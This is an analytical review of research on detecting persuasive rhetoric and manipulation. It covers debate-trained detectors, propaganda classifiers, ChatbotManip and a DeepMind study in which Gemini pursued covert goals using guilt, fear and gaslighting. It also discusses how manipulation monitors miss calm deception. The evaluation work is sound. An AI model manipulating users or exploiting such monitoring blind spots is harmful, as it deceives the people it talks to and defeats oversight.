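Detectors need to handle small talk because persuasive conversations contain so much of it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), GPT-4o sorted the sentences from three persuasion scenarios by strategy. Between 31% and 52% of them contained no strategy, only things like greetings and chit-chat. Ji and colleagues' detector was trained on many arguments that lack a given strategy, but on no text that isn't arguing for anything, so its scores for sentences like "How was your weekend?" are largely arbitrary. This is one of the easiest gaps to close, because ordinary conversation is plentiful and most of it needs little labelling.

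Long turns are also difficult to score. The debate arguments average 63 words, and RoBERTa can read only about 400 words at a time. A user therefore has to cut a longer speech into pieces, and an emotional story may seem less moving when its ending falls into the next piece. If the pieces are too large, one moving sentence among dull paragraphs may have little effect on the score.

Rudeness could raise or lower the scores. A detector that has rarely seen insults might miss the anger in them, or might treat any hostile word as an emotional appeal. The typology doesn't help much, because an attack on an opponent's character fits none of the four strategies unless it also expresses a feeling or a moral judgement.

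The missing rapport makes the training data less like human persuasion and also less like that of real chatbots, because no one edits out a chatbot's polite phrases before the public reads them. Real chatbots also talk to particular people. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested 13 models in 16 languages and found differences in persuasive language that matched gender stereotypes in every model. Ji and colleagues' debaters had no information about their opponent except a stance, so the training data can't show how a model adapts its appeal to the person it is talking to.

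## Do detectors trained on machine-written debates work on human persuasion?

Whether these gaps matter in practice depends on how well a detector scores arguments made by people. Ji and colleagues tested this on the 147 arguments from US presidential debates that their volunteers had rated. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the detector's scores and the volunteers' ratings, next to the earlier results for synthetic debates.

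| Strategy | Synthetic debates | Presidential debates |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.607 | 0.618 |
| Empirical | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Emotional | 0.644 | 0.567 |
| Moral | 0.729 | 0.618 |

The average falls only from 0.65 to 0.60. With 147 arguments, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.70, so most of these changes could be due to chance. Only the drop for moral arguments is unlikely to be due to chance, and even that is borderline. It may have happened because the politicians often pass moral judgement in a word or two. If the volunteers' ratings were as noisy here as for the synthetic debates, the noise ceiling is again about 0.74, and the detector comes fairly close to it.

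This is the best evidence that the method works on human speech, but presidential debates are an easy case because, like the training data, they have two opponents who argue about American policy and don't expect to convince each other. Ji and colleagues had no GPT-4o ratings for these arguments, so when the detector and the volunteers disagree, nobody can tell whether the detector copied GPT-4o badly or copied one of GPT-4o's mistakes.

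### Nine labels from other collections

Ji and colleagues also ran the detector on existing collections of texts that people had labeled for related techniques. For each label, they compared the detector's average score on texts with that label to its average score on the other texts in the collection.

| Label | Kind of text | Strategy tested | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery slope | Presidential debates | Causal | 0.409 |
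| Moral emotion | Online petitions | Moral | 0.225 |
| Appeal to emotion | Presidential debates | Emotional | 0.200 |
| False cause | Presidential debates | Causal | 0.193 |
| Personal story | Charity appeals | Emotional | 0.160 |
| Credibility | Charity appeals | Empirical | 0.147 |
| Appeal to authority | Presidential debates | Empirical | 0.100 |
| Evidence | Requests for rentals and pizza | Empirical | 0.059 |
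| Logical appeal | Charity appeals | Causal | 0.047 |

All nine gaps are in the expected direction and statistically significant (p < 0.001), meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce gaps this large. But even a tiny gap can be significant if there are enough texts. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each group contains 1,000 texts, the standard error of the gap is 0.25 × √(2/1000) ≈ 0.011. A gap of 0.047 would then be more than four standard errors from zero, which is enough for p < 0.001.

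Suppose a detector uses the same scores to classify single texts, flagging any that score 0.6 or higher. Texts without a logical appeal average 0.40, and those with one average 0.447. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the detector would flag 27% of the texts with a logical appeal and 21% of those without. Given one text of each kind, it would score the one with the logical appeal higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the gap between the averages were 0.409, as it is for slippery slope, the detector would flag 80% of the labelled texts and order a pair correctly 88% of the time.

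The averages and the standard deviation in this example are invented. Ji and colleagues report the gaps but not the spread of the scores, and a smaller spread would make the same gap more useful. The share of correctly ordered pairs would have been a better statistic to publish, because it doesn't grow with the number of texts.

Some of the small gaps may also arise because the labels don't match the strategies. In the collection of debate fallacies, an "appeal to authority" can mean naming an authority who agrees with the speaker "without providing any relevant evidence". Ji and colleagues define an empirical argument as one that relies on evidence, including citations. "The generals all support my plan" is clearly an appeal to authority, but it may not be an empirical argument, and a detector that applied Ji and colleagues' definition well could give it a low score. The gap of 0.100 is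 therefore not clear evidence for or against the detector.

Personal stories have a similar problem, because Ji and colleagues tested them as a sign of emotional argument but their typology lists anecdotes as empirical evidence. The "logical appeal" label covers both reasoning and evidence, so it falls partly under the causal category and partly under the empirical one. "Moral emotion" fits the typology better, because Ji and colleagues deliberately classify feelings such as compassion and contempt as moral.

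The slippery-slope result also fits well, since a slippery slope is a prediction that one act will lead to disaster. The result may slightly overstate how well the detector works, because the comparison texts came from the same collection of fallacies, and many of those, such as appeals to emotion, needn't include a prediction.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the detector works best on arguments with a formal, debate-like structure. The two smallest gaps, both from everyday requests, support this. But the gaps for credibility and personal stories in charity appeals are larger than the gap for appeals to authority in presidential debates. How well the label fits therefore probably matters about as much as the setting.

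### Do the scores help to predict what people find convincing?

Another test avoids matching labels. If the strategy scores measure something real in human arguments, they should help a program predict which arguments people rate highly. Ji and colleagues trained BERT to predict these ratings from the text alone, then trained it again with the detector's four scores as extra input.

The team tested the program in two ways on five datasets. Within each dataset, they trained it on 80% of the arguments and tested it on a held-out 10%. Across datasets, they trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. The figures are Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

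| Dataset | Within, text alone | Gain from strategy scores | Across, text alone | Gain from strategy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvArg | 0.647 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.041 |
| IBM-30k | 0.502 | 0.014 | 0.290 | 0.019 |
| IBM-5.3k | 0.456 | 0.022 | 0.380 | 0.020 |
| IAC | 0.670 | 0.008 | 0.349 | 0.040 |
| IDEA | 0.263 | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.001 |

The average gain is 0.030 within datasets and 0.024 across them. IDEA, a set of arguments from a debate education website, has both the largest gain, within datasets, and the smallest, across them. The largest gain was measured on only 120 test arguments and varied a lot between training runs. Without IDEA, the average gain within datasets is 0.019. The smallest gain is unsurprising, because a program trained on the other four datasets could hardly predict IDEA's ratings, with or without the scores.

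Moving to a new dataset matters far more than adding the strategy scores. The move cuts the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.27, and the scores recover about a tenth of that loss. The scores seem to carry some information about human text, since eight of the ten gains are at least 0.014, but there is no control to show whether the gains depend on rhetoric. The scores come from a second language model trained on thousands of extra arguments, so four scores for something unrelated to rhetoric, such as formality, might also have helped.

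Some of the ratings measure something other than persuasion. For the two IBM datasets, annotators decided whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech. The IAC ratings measure how easily a sentence can be interpreted as an argument. None of the five datasets records whether a reader changed their mind.

### From GPT-4o dialogues to charity appeals

Jaipersaud and colleagues tested a larger shift between training and test data. They trained linear probes on roughly 100 GPT-4o dialogues per class, then applied them to real conversations full of small talk. One probe estimates whether the listener has been persuaded, and another classifies appeals as logical, emotional or credibility-based.

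The team tested the probes on two collections. Dialogues in DailyPersuasion, which GPT-4 wrote, have about 10 turns and get straight to the point. In the charity collection, one person asks another for a donation, and conversations average 20 turns, including greetings and goodbyes. A conversation counted as successful if the listener decided to donate. The team fed each conversation to the probe turn by turn and measured how often the probe scored a successful conversation higher than a failed one.

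The probe's performance peaked at different points in the two collections. On the GPT-4 dialogues it did badly until the last turn or two and then became almost perfect, because the listener typically objects until the end and then gives in. On the charity conversations it did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually said whether they would give, and it got worse on later turns. In one conversation the listener agreed on turn 10 of 20, and the rest was logistics and pleasantries.

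In one conversation where persuasion failed, the probe's estimate dropped sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that", then rose again near the end, at "Have a nice day!" The probe seems to have learned partly to recognise friendliness, which accompanies agreement in GPT-4o's dialogues but is ordinary politeness between human strangers.

The same difference in timing appeared when the team asked GPT-4.1 to mark the turn at which each listener was persuaded, so it isn't just a quirk of the probe. One of the researchers checked 26 of GPT-4.1's answers on the charity conversations and disagreed with four. A monitor that scores only finished conversations would therefore use this probe at one of the points where it performs worst. Taking the highest score from any turn would avoid that problem, but a single cheerful goodbye could then trigger a false alarm.

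The charity test also included machine-written conversations. Failed conversations were scarce, so the team had GPT-4.1 write more. The final set had 232 successes, all from human conversations, and 169 failures, some of them machine-written. If GPT-4.1's refusals are blunter than real ones, they make the test easier. For example, suppose half the failures were machine-written, and the probe ranked a success above a failure 95% of the time for those but only 65% of the time for the human ones. The overall figure would be 80%, which would overstate how well the probe works on human conversations. Results for the human conversations alone would show whether this happened.

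GPT-4 and a human annotator had low agreement on rhetorical strategies (κ = 0.33), so the team used GPT-4.1-Nano's labels as the reference instead of human labels. At each turn, they compared the average mix of strategies the probe found with the average mix GPT-4.1-Nano found. The probe, which reads Llama's internal activations, came closer to the reference than prompting Llama directly did.

Comparing average mixes is a weak test, however, because two labellers can have the same mix and still disagree about many individual appeals. Suppose each calls 60% of appeals credibility-based and 40% emotional, but chooses them at random. They would agree on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the appeals. The reference is also flawed, since GPT-4.1-Nano found mostly emotional appeals in the first three turns, when people were mostly saying hello. The study gives decent evidence that a probe trained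 on synthetic dialogues can track a decision to donate, but almost none that it can identify the strategy a person is using.

### Detectors trained on human text lose accuracy too

To judge these losses, we need to know how well a detector trained on human text works on a different kind of text. In *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2026), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues tested a detector trained on news articles on Facebook ads from the 2022 Australian election. It correctly classified sentences as persuasive or not 59.4% of the time. The same kind of model reached 82.4% after training on 493 sentences from the ads.

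The news detector's 59.4% was only slightly better than it would have scored by always answering "persuasive", since about 56% of the labelled ad sentences were persuasive. Meguellati and colleagues blame the ads' informal, emotional language and short, direct format. It probably also hurt that the detector had learned from French articles translated into English, and that the news labels covered 23 techniques while the ad labels covered only the five most common.

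Sudharsan and Pacheco (2025), in *Cross-Domain Persuasion Detection with Argumentative Features*, found even larger drops on a harder task, predicting whether an argument was successful, unsuccessful or neutral. Success meant changing the original poster's mind on Reddit, or being on the winning side in the US Supreme Court.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | F1 with tags for claims and premises |
|---|---|---|---|
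| Reddit | Reddit | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Reddit | Supreme Court | 0.311 | 0.377 |
| Supreme Court | Supreme Court | 0.689 | 0.698 |
| Supreme Court | Reddit | 0.172 | 0.197 |

If the three classes are equally common, a program that always gives the same answer gets a macro F1 of 0.167, so the Supreme Court model had learned almost nothing that applied to Reddit. The Reddit model did no better on the essays in Anthropic's persuasion dataset, with an F1 of 0.292. Tagging each part of an argument as a claim or a premise raised F1 in every new setting, but never by more than 0.07. Part of the problem is that judges decide cases on the law and the facts as well as on how well someone argues.

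Many researchers now plan for scores to shift between settings. In *Predicting Convincingness in Political Speech*, Verma, Marreddy and Mehler (2026) trained a model to choose the more convincing of two pieces of evidence, which it did correctly 78% of the time. They then used it to compare arguments from presidential campaign speeches. They preferred comparisons because absolute scores often lose their calibration in a new domain, so a 0.7 no longer means what it did in training. For the same reason, an alarm threshold set for Ji and colleagues' detector using synthetic debates might be badly off on real speeches.

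A fall from 0.65 to 0.60 looks very good beside these baselines, but Ji and colleagues moved only from simulated political debates to real ones, a much smaller change than from news to Facebook ads or from Reddit to the Supreme Court. Their detector's results were also weak on charity appeals and pizza requests, which differ more from the debates it was trained on. The difference between the training and test settings may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote the training text. To find out, researchers would have to train one detector on human debates and another on synthetic ones, with the same labels and the same number of examples, and test both in a third setting.

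### The opposite direction: from human news to machine propaganda

A detector trained on human writing can also work on machine text, at least when that text is blatant. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained one program to recognise propaganda articles and six more to recognise one technique each, all on human-written news. They then had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write propaganda and neutral articles on the same claims.

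Three expert annotators read 200 of the Llama articles without seeing the detector's verdicts. On whether an article was propaganda, the detector agreed with them at κ between 0.86 and 0.97, which is about as well as they agreed with each other. For single techniques the agreement was much lower:

| Technique | κ between detector and annotators |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.70–0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.45–0.52 |
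| Name-calling | 0.45–0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.40–0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.03–0.37 |

Jose and colleagues therefore dropped "doubt" from their analysis. Some of the errors they describe occurred because the detector labeled words without using their context. It marked "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving, and a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language.

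The high agreement on whole articles has two likely explanations besides a good detector. The propaganda prompt included instructions to take an "extreme and uncompromising viewpoint" in a passionate tone, while the neutral prompt included an instruction to remove emotional language, so few articles were borderline. Also, the same three annotators had labelled 481 of the 844 articles in the detector's training set, so it partly learned their idea of propaganda. Another group of experts might agree with it less.

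The detector classed 99% of the propaganda articles by GPT-4o and Mistral as propaganda, and 77% of Llama's. It also flagged 14.4% of Llama's supposedly neutral articles and 24.5% of Mistral's, but none of GPT-4o's. Nobody checked the GPT-4o and Mistral articles by hand, so the flagged Mistral articles could be false alarms or could really have been slanted.

Jose and colleagues then used the detector to measure whether further training could stop Llama from writing propaganda when asked. The best method cut the share of articles the detector flagged from 77% to 10%. Two annotators read 50 of the new articles, and each judged at least 49 free of propaganda. The detector is good enough to measure a change that large.

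A detector trained on human propaganda can work on text written by models without the reverse being true. By the detector's count, Llama used name-calling about a third as often as human propagandists did, and all three models used more loaded language and flag-waving than the propagandists. Human propaganda still contains plenty of examples of every technique the models use, but a detector trained only on Llama's output would get far fewer examples of name-calling than human propaganda contains.

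### Does mixing human and synthetic text help?

An experiment with GPT-3.5 provided early evidence against relying on synthetic text alone. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for ten tasks on either real or machine-written examples and tested them all on real text. They also had 54 crowd workers compare how subjective the tasks were.

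| Task | Real examples | Synthetic | Synthetic, with real samples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Emotions in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcasm | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

These are macro F1 scores, in per cent, for classifiers based on BERT. On the six most subjective tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic examples scored an average of 27.4 points lower than those trained on real ones. The synthetic text was less varied than the real text, and this difference in variety was larger for the subjective tasks. On most tasks, the classifiers did better on texts whose labels people agreed on.

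Judging moral and emotional appeals is surely more like judging humour than identifying spam, given how much Ji and colleagues' volunteers disagreed about them. But the debate method avoids one weakness of Li and colleagues' experiment, which used the instruction given to GPT-3.5 as the label. If GPT-3.5 wrote an unfunny joke, the classifier was still trained to label it as funny. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may write more varied text.

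The easiest remedy in the experiment was to show GPT-3.5 a few real examples before it wrote each new one. This cut the average loss over the six subjective tasks from 27.4 points to 10.8. On irony in tweets, the resulting classifier beat the one trained on real data. Ji and colleagues showed human-written examples only to the labeller, so giving the debaters a few real speeches or forum posts to imitate would be an easy improvement to try.

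Adding synthetic text to human training data seems to help weaker classifiers most. In *A Benchmark for Cross-Domain Argumentative Stance Classification on Social Media*, Yuan, Xi and Singh (2025) trained three older kinds of classifier on human arguments to label each argument as supporting a claim, opposing it or doing neither. They then retrained them with 9,858 additional arguments built from GPT-3's output and tested them again on the same human text. On Reddit arguments, the average F1 rose by 0.11 for the simplest classifier, 0.08 for the next and 0.06 for the most sophisticated. On arguments from debate websites, the gains were 0.14, 0.08 and 0.04.

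Yuan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from synthetic text for fine-tuned language models, the kind Ji and colleagues use. These models have already been trained on a lot of English, so they probably need extra examples less. Synthetic text may still help fill in a rare category. Few of the Reddit arguments supported the claim, and adding synthetic text raised the simplest classifier's F1 on those from 0.14 to 0.33.

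The most impressive-looking results in propaganda research don't show whether these detectors work on human persuasion. *PropaInsight* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) introduced PropaGaze, a dataset of 79 human-written articles with human labels and 1,090 articles written by GPT-4. For each synthetic article, GPT-3.5 summarised a real news story, and GPT-4 rewrote the summary from one party's point of view using randomly chosen propaganda techniques. Training a Llama model on the full synthetic training set instead of a small sample of it raised the model's F1 for naming techniques from 0.21 to 0.61 on articles about the war in Ukraine, and from 0.28 to 0.45 on articles about politics.

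Both of those test sets were also synthetic, so the gains show that training on more GPT-4 articles helps a model analyse GPT-4 articles. On the human-written articles, the same model scored 0.19 after training on the few human examples available. Liu and colleagues report that synthetic articles are a useful supplement when human labels are scarce or come from another domain, but any such benefit has to be measured on human text, and the jump to 0.61 does not indicate how large it would be.

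A few hundred human examples from the setting where a detector will be used may help more than thousands of synthetic ones from a different setting. In Meguellati and colleagues' study, 493 labelled sentences raised accuracy on Facebook ads from barely above guessing to 82%. Someone who wants to use the debate detector on charity appeals, for example, could label a similar number of real appeals and train two versions, one on the appeals alone and one on the synthetic debates and then the appeals. Comparing the two on new appeals would show whether the synthetic debates were needed.

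## Does finding a rhetorical appeal mean finding manipulation?

Even if a detector found every moral and emotional appeal in human writing, anyone using it against manipulation would still have to show that these appeals are a good sign of manipulation. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a score measures what it is said to measure. Ji and colleagues claim only to detect rhetoric, and they treat their rhetorical strategies as independent of truth.

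### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle reviews the main proposals in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026).

Many philosophers tie manipulation to deception. Under Robert Goodin's 1980 test, an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the will of the person it affects. On Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the proper standard, such as guilt over something harmless. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, points out that this definition depends on what the influencer intends. A salesman who repeats a false claim is manipulating people if he knows it is false, but not if he believes it. Others, such as Jason Hanna, look at whether the resulting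 belief or emotion is faulty, so the sincere salesman might be manipulating people too.

Other accounts say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more practical version, in which manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. An example might be a surgeon saying "90% survive" instead of "10% die" to steer a patient towards an operation. But most people would also call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though they are hard to miss.

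Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield therefore look for hidden intent rather than hidden influence. This criterion fits the false friend well, but it fits a teenager who nags for a new phone less well, because the parents know what the teenager wants.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition combines deception with playing on a person's supposed weakness. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King add pressure that falls short of force, as when a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug.

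How much of this is visible in a text? An insurance chatbot might write, "The price goes up at midnight, and I'd hate to think of your children being left with nothing."

| Account | What would make the message manipulative | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The price isn't going up | The company's price list |
| Bypassing reason | Fear and hurry stop customers from thinking it over | Experiments on customers |
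| Hidden intent | The chatbot poses as a neutral adviser but has orders to sell | The chatbot's instructions |
| Exploiting weakness | The chatbot is using what it knows about a recent bereavement | The customer's history |
| Pressure | The chatbot makes it unpleasant to refuse | Mostly the chat itself |

A classifier that reads only this message would give it the same score in every case. Giving it the whole chat would help, especially if the customer had mentioned the bereavement earlier. A chatbot's intent is also easier to check than a human persuader's, because operators write down the chatbot's instructions. An auditor who could read those instructions would learn more about hidden intent than any detector could infer from the wording.

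Honest emotional appeals, like the seat-belt message, are a further difficulty because somebody has to decide which appeals are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. El-Sayed and colleagues also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may give a client sound evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same conversation.

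### Asking people to label manipulation directly

One way round the problem is to train detectors on labels for manipulation instead of rhetoric. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write chats between an assistant and a user. Each prompt contained a scenario and an outcome to steer the user towards, such as an airport assistant selling a family a paid pass for the security queue. The assistant was told to be helpful, to be persuasive, or to use one of seven tactics that Noggle describes, such as guilt-tripping. Seven people who had passed a screening test then rated 553 of the chats.

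The annotators found manipulation in about 84% of the chats where the prompt instructed the model to use a tactic, 75% of the merely persuasive chats and 10% of the helpful ones. They saw gaslighting in 56% of the merely persuasive chats, fear enhancement in 27% and guilt-tripping in 26%.

The 75% is the most interesting result, but it needs careful interpretation. The prompt template that Contro and colleagues print includes the words "Use this type of manipulation", followed by the tactic. If they put "persuasive" in the same slot without changing the rest, the prompts for those chats did include an instruction to manipulate. The low figure for helpful chats suggests that the word "manipulation" alone had little effect, but it could have had more when combined with an instruction to persuade. Each model also wrote the user's lines, so the user may have been unusually easy to influence.

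Three annotators each rated 100 of the chats to measure agreement. The table gives Krippendorff's α and Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when one answer is much more common than the other. The last two columns give F1 scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training on the task, and for a small BERT-based classifier trained on the annotators' labels.

| Label | α | AC1 | Gemini F1 | Small classifier F1 |
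|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in general | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Negging (undermining someone's self-esteem) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

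Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a chat was manipulative, but much less on which tactics it used. Of the seven tactics, peer pressure, which someone has to put into words, had the highest agreement on both measures. Gaslighting had the lowest AC1. The annotators' definition of gaslighting was causing people to doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. A good adviser who corrects a mistake does something similar, and telling the two apart requires knowing who is right. So the finding that 56% of persuasive chats contained gaslighting is less reliable than the finding that most of them were manipulative in some way.

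The small classifier's F1 of 0.81 is also barely better than always answering "manipulative", which would score about 0.80 because roughly two-thirds of the chats were manipulative. I estimated that share from the mix of prompts and how often people found each kind manipulative. Gemini's 0.91 is a real improvement on the 0.80 baseline.

These figures help explain why Contro and colleagues changed their summary. In the 2025 abstract, they describe small trained models as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is true of the average over all eight labels (0.61 and 0.62). In the abstract of the 2026 workshop version, on Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* page, they rank large untrained models higher and say that small ones need more work. The newer wording is fairer because, although the small classifier beats Gemini on five of the seven tactics, it often marks a chat as having no tactics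 or all of them, and it is clearly worse at deciding whether a chat is manipulative at all. Both versions conclude that detection isn't yet good enough for real oversight.

### Google DeepMind's test on 10,101 people

Contro and colleagues' labels show what looks manipulative to a reader, but not whether it would have worked on anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, measured the use of manipulative tactics ("propensity") separately from the resulting change in people ("efficacy").

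The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of shifting their opinion in a given direction. In half of the chats, the model was also instructed to use specific manipulative cues. In the other half, it was not given that instruction and was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

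Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition, donating part of their bonus, or staking a bonus on their chosen investment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

To measure propensity, a language model checked every response in the policy chats for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the person's surroundings (such as the news media), casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when they didn't.

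The checks on this judge gave mixed results. Its accuracy was 0.95 on clear examples labelled by outside professors. The researchers then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had ordinary people label it. Accuracy fell to 0.57, and precision was 0.70. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with the judge at α = 0.15 and with the ordinary people at α = −0.05. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned something closer to the experts' idea of manipulation. That may be so, but 0.15 is very low, which suggests that nobody can reliably judge the borderline cases.

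In the synthetic dialogues, where a language model played the participant, the rate of cues was 64.5% with instructions to use them and 22.3% without. In a control condition where the model only had to help the simulated person decide, it was 1.9%. The ratio between the first two rates, about 3 to 1, was roughly the same as with real participants, but both rates were more than twice as high. The researchers suspect that simulated participants behave differently from real ones. More adversarial prompts, which could be used because no real people were involved, may also have raised the rates. An estimate of how often a chatbot manipulates people could be badly wrong if it is based only on simulated chats.

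### Do more cues mean more influence?

The next table shows how many of the participants who started on the opposite side switched to the side the model or the cards favoured.

| Topic | Chat, told to use cues | Chat, covert goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, the instruction to use cues more than tripled the number of cues, but the model changed hardly any more minds. The difference between 49% and 46% isn't statistically significant, and neither is the difference on finance. The instruction did make a difference on health, where the model without it did no better than the cards. The researchers counted cues only in the policy chats, so we don't know whether cues caused the difference on health.

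Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A cue count that predicts influence in one country might therefore not predict it in another.

Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings. None of the cues was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

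Still, a rhetoric detector based on Ji and colleagues' typology would be best at finding the cues that went with less belief change. Fear and guilt fit the typology well, as emotional and moral appeals, but maligning a group fits only partly, and casting doubt on the news has no clear place in it.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested existing detection methods more directly. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. They then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation and deception. For nearly all the scores, the correlation with how far people's beliefs moved was between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception was a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, with a still very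 weak correlation of 0.14.

Asking a model to predict the change directly worked better. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual shifts. This task was easier, though, because GPT-4o was given each person's starting opinion, and someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can't move up much. Shen and colleagues also compared the detection scores with an odd target, the absolute size of the shift, so a person who moved 20 points away from the advice counted the same as one who moved 20 points toward it.

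Neither study shows that the detectors fail to find manipulation. A failed attempt at manipulation is still an attempt, and the DeepMind researchers treat it as a harm in itself because it disrespects the person's reasoning. A change of mind may also come from good arguments. But the two studies do rule out the common shortcut of counting manipulative phrases and reporting the total as a measure of a chatbot's influence. A phrase count also wouldn't establish a breach of the EU's AI Act, which, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out, prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

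### Film scripts and reality television

*MentalManip* (2024) uses a large collection of film dialogue instead of model-written examples, to get richer and more varied language than models produce. It sorts the manipulation by technique and by the victim's vulnerability, using a scheme from George Simon's book *In Sheep's Clothing*.

Manipulation is rare even in films, so the team had to filter the scripts first. GPT-4 was a poor filter. Of 1,378 dialogues that it flagged and the researchers checked, only 464 were manipulative, a precision of 34%. According to Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024), an article about the research, models tended to mistake swearing and general toxicity for manipulation. Treating passion as manipulation is the same kind of error. The final filter relied on key phrases and a trained classifier, so the dataset probably contains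 too many manipulators who use recognisable phrases.

*SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) objects that films follow tropes and may not reflect everyday conversation. Its dataset, MultiManip, comes from reality television, where several people may be scheming at once. The dataset is small; Shen and colleagues count 220 dialogues. The participants largely speak for themselves, but they know they are being filmed, and producers choose the most dramatic scenes.

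For manipulation between people, dialogue from film and television is probably closer to life than a model's output. A screenwriter usually has a particular relationship in mind, whereas a model told to write guilt-tripping tends to produce a textbook case. But film is biased toward obvious manipulation, because the audience has to notice that a character is manipulative, and the victim in real life often doesn't. Reality television has a milder form of this bias.

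The answer changes for monitoring chatbots, because there the text is a model's output. *ChatbotManip* has the right kind of manipulator but an artificial victim. Film scripts have neither a chatbot nor a real victim. The best material is the kind collected by Shen and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers, in which a real person talks to a model whose instructions are on record. It costs more to gather than the others, and it is likely to underrepresent the worst cases because researchers have to keep the stakes low to avoid harming anyone. Training the same detector on each kind of data and testing every version on conversations with real people would show how much the source of the training data matters.

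### A warning sign or a measure of style?

There is a reasonable case for using these scores as a warning sign. In the DeepMind chats, cues were 3.4 times as common when the model was instructed to use them. Suppose a chat has ten responses and cues occur independently at the rates the study found. A rule that flags chats with cues in at least two responses would flag 86% of chats with such instructions and 22% of those without. Real cues surely cluster, so the true figures would be less clear-cut, but the count clearly gives some information about what the operator asked for.

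Warnings can also help the person in the chat. In an experiment described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an agent that was trying to push them towards a negative belief. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards its goal on a 100-point scale, but only 3.3 points (78% less) when the interface disclosed the manipulation during the conversation. This large effect makes the accuracy of the warning more important, since a false one might turn people away from honest advice just as effectively.

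The case against equating rhetorical appeals with manipulation is that rhetoric scores respond mainly to wording. Some researchers intend this. Under the labelling prompt in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), an argument with emotional content in neutral language has no emotional appeal. Ji and colleagues' definition similarly refers to "impassioned or provocative language". Under such rules, the seat-belt message gets a high score and the made-up supplement trial a low one. A model that wins an argument through the volume of its factual claims wouldn't be scored as emotional at all.

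In the DeepMind policy results, the chats with only a covert goal had less than a third of the cues and changed about as many minds. Their instructions forbade deception, so much of that influence may have been honest. But an operator could give a model the same calm manner without forbidding it to lie, and cue counts would then stay low even when the model deceived people.

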